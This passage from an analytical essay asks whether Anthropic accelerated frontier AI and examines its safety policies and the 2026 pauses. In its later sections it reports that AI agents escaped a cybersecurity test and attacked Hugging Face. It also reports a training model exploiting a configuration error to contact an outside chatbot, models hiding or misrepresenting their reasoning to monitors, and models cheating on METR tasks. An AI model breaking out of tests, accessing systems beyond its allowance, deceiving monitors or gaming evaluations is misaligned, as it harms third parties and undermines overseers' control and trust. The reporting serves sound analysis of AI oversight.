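The last result is a hundred times the second. Raising the 50% chance of a trigger can at most double the estimate, however persuasive Hao's account is. The other two inputs affect the estimate much more.

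The 5% figure could be ten times too low for the funders as a group, particularly if their refusal would also have discouraged early employees from joining. The funders could also have made a difference even if Anthropic would have existed without them. If their money only allowed Anthropic to finish Claude by the autumn of 2022 instead of a year later, then without that money OpenAI would have had no rumour to react to.

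An effect of 40 weeks is harder to defend. It would require investors to have stayed much less interested in AI for most of 2023, even after seeing GPT-4. That might have happened if OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to software developers, as it did at first with GPT-3, and Google had remained cautious. The release may also have started a rivalry that would never otherwise have developed, as Habryka feared.

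There is also a reason to lower the estimate. Christiano imagined that OpenAI never released ChatGPT, but without Anthropic, OpenAI might have released the same chatbot a few weeks later. Most of the new investment would then have been delayed by only a few weeks.

All the published figures date from 2023, and investors have since spent far more than either side discussed. By mid-2026 Anthropic alone had raised about 14 times the $10 billion that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. If that growth would have happened anyway, the original $10 billion was a small sum that arrived slightly early, and Christiano's range looks about right. If ChatGPT started the boom, $10 billion was much too low an estimate, but ChatGPT's effect on timelines still depends on how much later the boom would otherwise have begun. GPT-4 was due within 15 weeks, so the boom would probably have begun at most 15 weeks later.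 The calculation also covers only ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when Anthropic had no customers, and leaves out the effect of the much more capable models Anthropic has sold since.

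## Anthropic at the frontier and the pace of AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2022, when Anthropic had no product, Dario Amodei said that researchers had to build large models to study their dangers, but that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than anyone else's. He also said the company should avoid stirring up excitement about giant models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Anthropic has since released the most capable public model at least three times, by one widely used measure.

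### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

Anthropic has not promised in its written statements to avoid leading the field. In a March 2023 essay, it acknowledged that research on large models could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic promises additional safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability. This restricts how it handles powerful models but does not stop it from releasing the best one.

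Several people recall hearing something stronger in private. In an online post that has since disappeared, Moskovitz wrote that he had understood Anthropic to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, talked to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar idea. As Gwern remembers it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but sell access only to "second-best models", to stay competitive without pushing its rivals. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

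The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat competing models on most common tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise to hold back. Some employees replied that holding back had been a strategic priority for a time, but never an explicit commitment. The critics also cited a 2023 investor pitch, which predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern thought both accounts could be true, because a company might keep its best models to itself and still be so far ahead that newcomers gave up. Another commenter doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell a better product than OpenAI's.

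Three people are unlikely to have misheard in the same way, and Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 fits the policy they describe. But all three accounts rely on conversations, and nobody has produced a document. Even if Amodei said exactly what they remember, an investor could not have enforced it, so the funders had no binding condition in Oehmke and Opp's terms.

It is also unclear whether Claude 3 Opus advanced the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 and GPT-4, which was almost a year older, scored 126.2. Anthropic's two later records were also narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's best model by 1.2 points in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points in June 2026. The margin of error is usually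 several points, which is larger than any of these leads. If Anthropic's promise was to let a competitor reach each level first, the company more or less kept it with Claude 3 Opus.

Whatever the policy was, Anthropic's leaders no longer talk this way. Amodei later wrote that he and the US government both wanted America to extend its lead in AI. Futurism reported that in 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense for Anthropic to restrain itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

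### Looking for a break in the trend

If Anthropic made the whole field move faster, progress might have sped up visibly after the company became a serious competitor. Researchers track test scores, the length of tasks AI can do, and the computing power developers use for training, any of which could show such a change.

The first is the least informative. Globaia, a group that visualises global data, puts growth in computing power at about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a company's presence led every developer to use 10% more computing power, developers would reach each level only three weeks earlier. A single average rate cannot reveal such a change. Even a jump in growth might come from cheaper chips or the success of ChatGPT.

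Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI test results rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came a month after Anthropic released Claude 3, which suggests a possible link. But Epoch AI also found that progress on the other main measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up six months later, in October 2024. The method assumes a single turning point, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

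A change in technique explains the speed-up better. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual programming problems with few attempts, showed no acceleration.

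Even this does not isolate one cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, and more computing power to produce each answer, at about the same time as reasoning models appeared. These methods work best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, which make up most of the three measures that sped up. Competition from Anthropic, which had caught up with GPT-4, could still have led OpenAI to develop reasoning models sooner, and the dates alone cannot rule this out. Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so they cannot show whether progress changed when Anthropic started in 2021.

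The third measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can run unattended. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of more than 5 hours.

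The choice of tasks greatly affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Recent estimates are even less certain. According to Understanding AI, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

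These measures are too noisy to detect an effect of the size people argue about. Epoch estimates that progress since the first reasoning models has been 14 points a year. If competition from Anthropic makes the whole field move 10% faster, progress without Anthropic would have been 12.7 points a year. By June 2026 the difference would have been about 2 points, or nearly two months of progress. But Epoch's predicted range for the next leading model's score that month was 8 points wide, so Anthropic could have sped up AI by that much without causing a visible break in the trend.

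### How long rivals take to catch up

Another approach is to measure how long it took a different company to match each leading model. If rivals always catch up within a few months, removing one company should delay the frontier by a few months at most.

Models have held the lead for less time since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Rivals take longer than that to catch up, because companies often overtake their own models. In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, a different developer matched the leading score after a median of 96 days.

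Anthropic was often the company that caught up. The table compares the actual wait with what the wait would have been without Anthropic's models, assuming every other company's releases stayed the same.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to match it | Wait | First rival other than Anthropic | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anthropic | 11.6 months | Google | 14.0 months |
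| o1 | December 2024 | Google | 3.4 months | Google | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google | 3.4 months | Google | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Anthropic | 4.1 months | Moonshot (China) | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.7 months | Moonshot (China) | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 months | None by September | Over 5.9 months |
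| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Anthropic | 1.5 months | None by September | Over 4.3 months |

From late 2024 until the end of 2025, Anthropic made no difference to how quickly rivals caught up with these models. Since then it has been the only company close behind OpenAI. The short gaps of 2026 are poor evidence that Anthropic is replaceable, because they would not have been short without it.

Small differences in score can change these waits greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, and if that counts as a match, the wait falls from 4.1 months to under 2. Release dates also don't show what companies have built but not yet released. Anthropic gave selected partners its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to everyone.

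Catch-up times also reflect companies' ability to learn from one another. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders had been slower, Chinese developers might have been slower too, because they can study the leaders' products and would have had less to catch up with. Short gaps can even be a sign of harm, since they can occur because companies are rushing to keep up with each other as well as because they would have reached the same point at the same time anyway.

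### Coding agents

The clearest product race between Anthropic and its rivals is over coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a similar tool, Codex, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June.

OpenAI was already working on AI for programming, and its models had powered GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, since 2021. It released its own agent seven weeks after Claude Code appeared, which is hardly enough time to conceive and build one, although it may have hurried the release. Anthropic's more important contribution was probably to show how much programmers would pay for such a tool, which gave every AI company a reason to concentrate on code.

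The two companies have since released models at nearly the same time. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July, a month after Fable 5, and advertised that it came within one point of Anthropic's model on an independent index at roughly half the cost. OpenAI must have been developing Sol well before Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's launch could have affected Sol's price and release date more than its abilities. But a company that expects rival launches will also plan its training around them.

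Coding agents affect the pace of AI more than most products do because AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that another, heavily redacted METR study from the same month suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

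Agents are still much weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling far shorter tasks in real research than test scores imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Anthropic has not published equally detailed data, so the claim that its pace has doubled is harder to check.

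If Anthropic made such tools arrive sooner, it moved AI development forward by less time than it moved the tools themselves. Suppose that agents double the speed of research and would have arrived three months later without Anthropic. During those three months the field would have done three months' work instead of six, and at the doubled speed it could make up the difference in six weeks. If agents speed up research by only 20%, making up for the same delay would take two weeks. Six weeks is a generous estimate for a three-month delay because it assumes that the doubling reported at one company applies to the whole field.

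### Would another company have taken its place?

The best evidence that OpenAI moves faster when it has a close competitor comes from periods when it didn't have one. For nearly a year after GPT-4, no rival matched it, and the best score on Epoch's index did not rise. Within six weeks of Claude 3 Opus matching GPT-4, OpenAI released a better version of GPT-4 Turbo. Similarly, the best score rose by about 3 points in the six months after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, when no other company quite matched it. It rose by more than 9 points in the seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead.

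These comparisons involve only a few models, and a company that releases nothing for a year may be training something much larger. But they fit how investors and customers would be expected to behave. A company that is half a year ahead can raise prices, test for longer and still win contracts. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had roughly that lead over every other company in 2026.

Anthropic may also have increased spending on data centres. It was a large customer of Amazon and Google, its main suppliers of computing power, and its models were among the best. If this led them to build data centres they would not otherwise have built, the field has more computing power as well as more competition, as in Gan's model. This is the most plausible way for Anthropic to have had an effect much larger than that of its own research.

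On the other hand, OpenAI would have had plenty of competition without Anthropic. Of the 17 records that followed GPT-4 in Epoch's data, OpenAI set 12, Anthropic three and Google two. The frontier gained 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and the margins by which Anthropic's models beat the previous best add up to only 2.3 points, or 6% of that gain. The largest jumps came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched the first of these in about four months, and Google matched o1 in little more than three, both without needing Anthropic's example.

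Many companies were also ready to become the third competitor. By mid-August 2026, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all had models 5 to 7.5 points behind Fable 5, a gap of four to six and a half months at the current rate of progress. Some would have had more money, staff and customers if Anthropic had not existed. If chips were the scarce resource, they could also have bought the ones Anthropic uses, and the total amount of research would have changed little.

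The argument that other companies would have taken Anthropic's place is convincing for 2024 and 2025, when Google was a strong enough rival to keep OpenAI under pressure. It is weaker for 2026. If OpenAI had had no close competitor over the past year and had worked a fifth more slowly, the frontier would now be where it was about ten weeks ago. The size of that slowdown is a guess, because OpenAI would still have had investors to satisfy and Chinese companies catching up. But it does suggest that Anthropic's largest effect on the pace of AI is recent, long after its early backers decided to invest.

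### If the founders had stayed at OpenAI

All these comparisons remove Anthropic's models but leave OpenAI as it was. Without Anthropic, some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where they had built GPT-3. OpenAI would then have had the people behind both leading families of models. In an economic model such as Loury's, where efforts add up, moving researchers between companies does not change the pace. A combined team might have been faster, because its members would have shared results and avoided training similar models twice, or slower, because OpenAI would have had less competition and one management deciding what to try.

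The safety consequences are just as hard to predict. If Amodei had kept enough influence at OpenAI to carry out his plan to delay releases, the company might have used a long lead to test its models more thoroughly. If he had lost the argument over delays, as he lost the one over the Microsoft agreement, he and his colleagues would have strengthened OpenAI without making it more careful.

The seven founders probably would not have stayed at OpenAI for long. In the 2022 interview, Amodei said that they had been trying to combine larger models with safety research inside a bigger organisation, and had concluded that they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to that work. Several had worked together at Google before OpenAI, and Google could have hired them back.

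This argument is a weak defense of the investors in particular. Amodei was already leaving when Tallinn contacted him, so refusing to fund Anthropic would not have kept the team at OpenAI. It might have sent the founders to Google, or to venture firms for a smaller first round.

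## Anthropic's safety commitments and whether rivals copied them

Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading the field speeds it up. He thinks the race to the top makes up for this, because other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and match its responsible practices to avoid losing staff. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this method but suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

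Dates can show whether a rival acted after Anthropic did, but not why it acted. Rivals often had other reasons to act, which came from governments, independent researchers or accidents.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so it needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide them in time, the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

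OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework five months after that.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Misuse for mass harm; models acting on their own | Cyberattacks; biological and similar weapons; persuasion; models acting on their own | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; models acting on their own; automated AI research |
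| How often to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute | Every twofold rise | Every sixfold rise |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Put the model on hold or add other protections |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Three companies are unlikely to have chosen the same unusual measure independently. Anthropic (2026) counts both rival frameworks as successes of its policy.

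But the companies could also have taken the idea from METR. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic with its policy, and published a general proposal for such policies a week after Anthropic's came out. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. A few days before the summit, OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, and used the British government's term, "responsible capability scaling". In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs, or a draft, in the last days before that deadline.

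Anthropic therefore probably influenced OpenAI most and had little direct effect on the companies that published to meet the deadline. Without Anthropic, METR would still have had its proposal and the British government would still have asked companies for their policies. But neither could have pointed to a leading developer that had already agreed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Other companies would probably still have published policies, perhaps a year later and in vaguer form.

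Laws have since made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI all draw on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Large developers must now publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, whether or not Anthropic continues to support the idea.

Anthropic's policy also affected its own conduct. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release for almost a week of tests, even though rivals were preparing launches and he was closing an investment that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests found the model less capable than the staff had feared. Amodei called the decision painful, but the delay was short.

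The safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 cost more. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous biological content. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers. OpenAI introduced comparable protections in July 2025, when it decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk. OpenAI's models were reaching the same level of ability as Anthropic's at about the same time, so OpenAI's own framework would have required protections whatever Anthropic did.

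### How the promises weakened

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level required. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having done so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out on the day of the release. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and later that the current version specified which capabilities would trigger ASL-4. It did, but it left out the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had also promised. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document, though not in its main list of revisions.

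The October 2024 revision also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025, so rivals may have copied Anthropic's exceptions as well as its promises.

Anthropic gave up its original pause commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

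Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time a laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to implement some higher-level safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

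Defenders of the new policy can argue that a promise nobody can keep is worth little, and that the policy adds commitments outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit it to independent reviewers in some circumstances, and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals.

Critics answer that the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not provide the safeguards. Competition and slow governments were foreseeable in 2023, so a commitment dropped because of them offered less protection than it appeared to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and that some no longer believe any AI company's promises about safety. Some employees had joined Anthropic partly because of the original policy. Anthropic's reasons for the change are plausible, but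 they would also apply to almost any burdensome promise in a competitive industry.

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after agents running on its models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had also found, after the attack, that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. By then Anthropic was on version 3.4 of its own safety policy. Both companies found that rules written for chatbots were hard to apply to agents, so competition was not the only reason for the revisions.

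### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect a majority of the directors. They also receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. This arrangement is meant to stop the board from gradually putting shareholders first as the sums of money grow and new people take charge.

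The Trust was slow to appoint directors. It chose the software executive Jay Kreps in May 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

In 2025 an Anthropic employee and a critic of the company argued online about whether the Trust provided real oversight. The employee said that Anthropic's managers might advise the trustees but had no control over whom the trustees appointed. He saw the Trust as a backstop that would matter if the company's leaders changed or lost sight of its mission, and had seen no problem that required it to intervene. He also said he would resign if Anthropic abolished the Trust without a good replacement.

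The critic agreed that the Trust had formal control but doubted that it made much difference. He said that appointments had come late, seats on the Trust had stayed empty, and the new directors were busy and had little expertise in AI risk. He cited a Time article reporting that, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel assured investors that the same could not happen at Anthropic. The employee said the article was wrong on several points. The critic still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but because of its executives rather than the Trust, and he wanted the trustees to oversee it full time.

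The Trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's management. The trustees may have agreed with every major decision, or won concessions in private. The February 2026 revision removed the company's best-known promise, which gave them an obvious occasion to object. If they did, they did not prevent the revision. In an open conflict they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023, and would need staff to trust their judgement at least as much as Amodei's.

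### Safety research and outside testing

Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, and rivals have used some of it. In October 2023 Anthropic showed that a technique called a sparse autoencoder could break a small language model's internal activity into features that people could interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the technique to much larger models in 2024. However, a group of mostly independent researchers had published nearly the same approach three weeks before Anthropic did. The technique would have existed without Anthropic, though the company's money and reputation probably helped it spread.

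Anthropic also got ideas from other companies. Its founders brought RLHF from OpenAI, which also did influential research on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In summer 2025 the two companies tested each other's models and published the results, which required both to cooperate. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers would probably have worked on safety elsewhere, but perhaps with less computing power and less say over what their employer released.

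Anthropic was not always first to work with governments. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had come closest to letting Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic calling such testing a nice idea that was hard to carry out. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute's American counterpart on the same day. The two institutes jointly tested a new Claude model in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Governments had created these institutes and were approaching all the large developers, so Anthropic's example was probably not decisive.

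Rivals followed Anthropic more clearly on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting them in September, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI later made the same commitment, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. OpenAI also had its own reason to accept scrutiny, because METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack the month before. thezvi praises both companies but says that neither has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because the companies want to protect commercial secrets.

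### Two California bills

SB 1047, introduced in California's legislature in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made it easier to sue them over a catastrophe. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company objected to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, and preferred to hold developers responsible if poor precautions led to a disaster. After legislators accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

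Critics think Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. One also claims that Anthropic's representatives privately argued against making policies like its own mandatory, but will not say at which meeting. The company's defenders can point out that Elon Musk of xAI was the only other head of a leading developer to speak up for the bill, and that a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law. Either way, the race to the top failed here, because OpenAI and Google did not change their positions to match Anthropic's.

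Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of danger. OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt companies that already met similar federal or European rules. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after Anthropic endorsed it, but he had commissioned an expert report on AI after his earlier veto, and SB 53 followed the report's advice on transparency. The bill would therefore probably have passed without Anthropic. The endorsement mainly undercut the argument that no serious AI company could accept such a law.

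In June 2026 Amodei wrote that other developers were beginning to accept positions Anthropic had held for years, but that policy was at least a year behind the technology. The proposals in his November essay go much further than SB 53. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules that block more capable models until safety catches up. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further.

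thezvi supports these aims but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not turn into a formality. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 alongside its more demanding voluntary policy. A company can thus be sincere about its own standards while giving the law only what it requires.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public, because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 to vetted users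 only. OpenAI had started its own restricted-access programme in February, so Anthropic's example may have affected when OpenAI released the model more than its decision to restrict access. Fable 5, a similar model Anthropic released in June, had safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI was the first of the two to stop training, after an accident in which its own models attacked Hugging Face. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* calls this an unusual step for a company that had greatly shortened its safety checks as competition grew. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the models involved in the attack because it had underestimated them. The company now requires continuous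 monitoring of its more capable models when they use tools, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of running them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 technology workers then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up instead.

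The August pause was too short to take OpenAI out of the race. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model caught it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, then resumed training without internet access.

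OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But David Robinson, who had helped write the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, resigned that autumn. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

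In late November, soon after Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

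A short wait has little effect on speed. If a new model made research 20% faster than the previous one did, waiting 14 days to use it would set the company back a little over 2 days, and waiting 90 days would set it back 15. If the new model doubled the pace, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The wait may still be useful if staff spend it looking for faults that a model could pass on to its successor. But the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei thinks right is probably a fair indication of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

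The six-week delay is a larger concession. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei argues the delay is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up a fifth to a third of Anthropic's mid-August lead over developers other than OpenAI. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

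In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible delay of this kind should lead rivals to slow down too. It is too early to tell whether it has. On 30 November OpenAI called for common limits on how capable AI becomes, but announced no new delay. It said its September pause had carried "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers kept to comparable standards. Evaluators with inside access could reduce that uncertainty by confirming that a rival has really stopped, which would make restraint easier. The order of events suggests that the accident at OpenAI did more to slow both companies than either company's example did. Amodei gave the accident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace, the other being that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

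*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first. The article draws on accounts given to Axios by more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits what both companies have said publicly about the limits of monitoring.

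OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees suggest reserving the most capable models for use inside the companies, which would protect the public from people who might misuse them. But a developer could still use such a model to build its successor, and rivals would have to guess how far ahead that developer was.

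## xAI and Safe Superintelligence, later rivals founded in the name of safety

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023. Two weeks later he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He may have been sincere about both, but the pause would also have given xAI, which had no model yet, time to catch up. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Neither company relied on money from effective altruists, so comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic helps show whether the troubles of those two companies had much to do with effective altruism.

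### Musk's case for a curious AI

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously. He wanted to build an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. That July he called politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and gave the example of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

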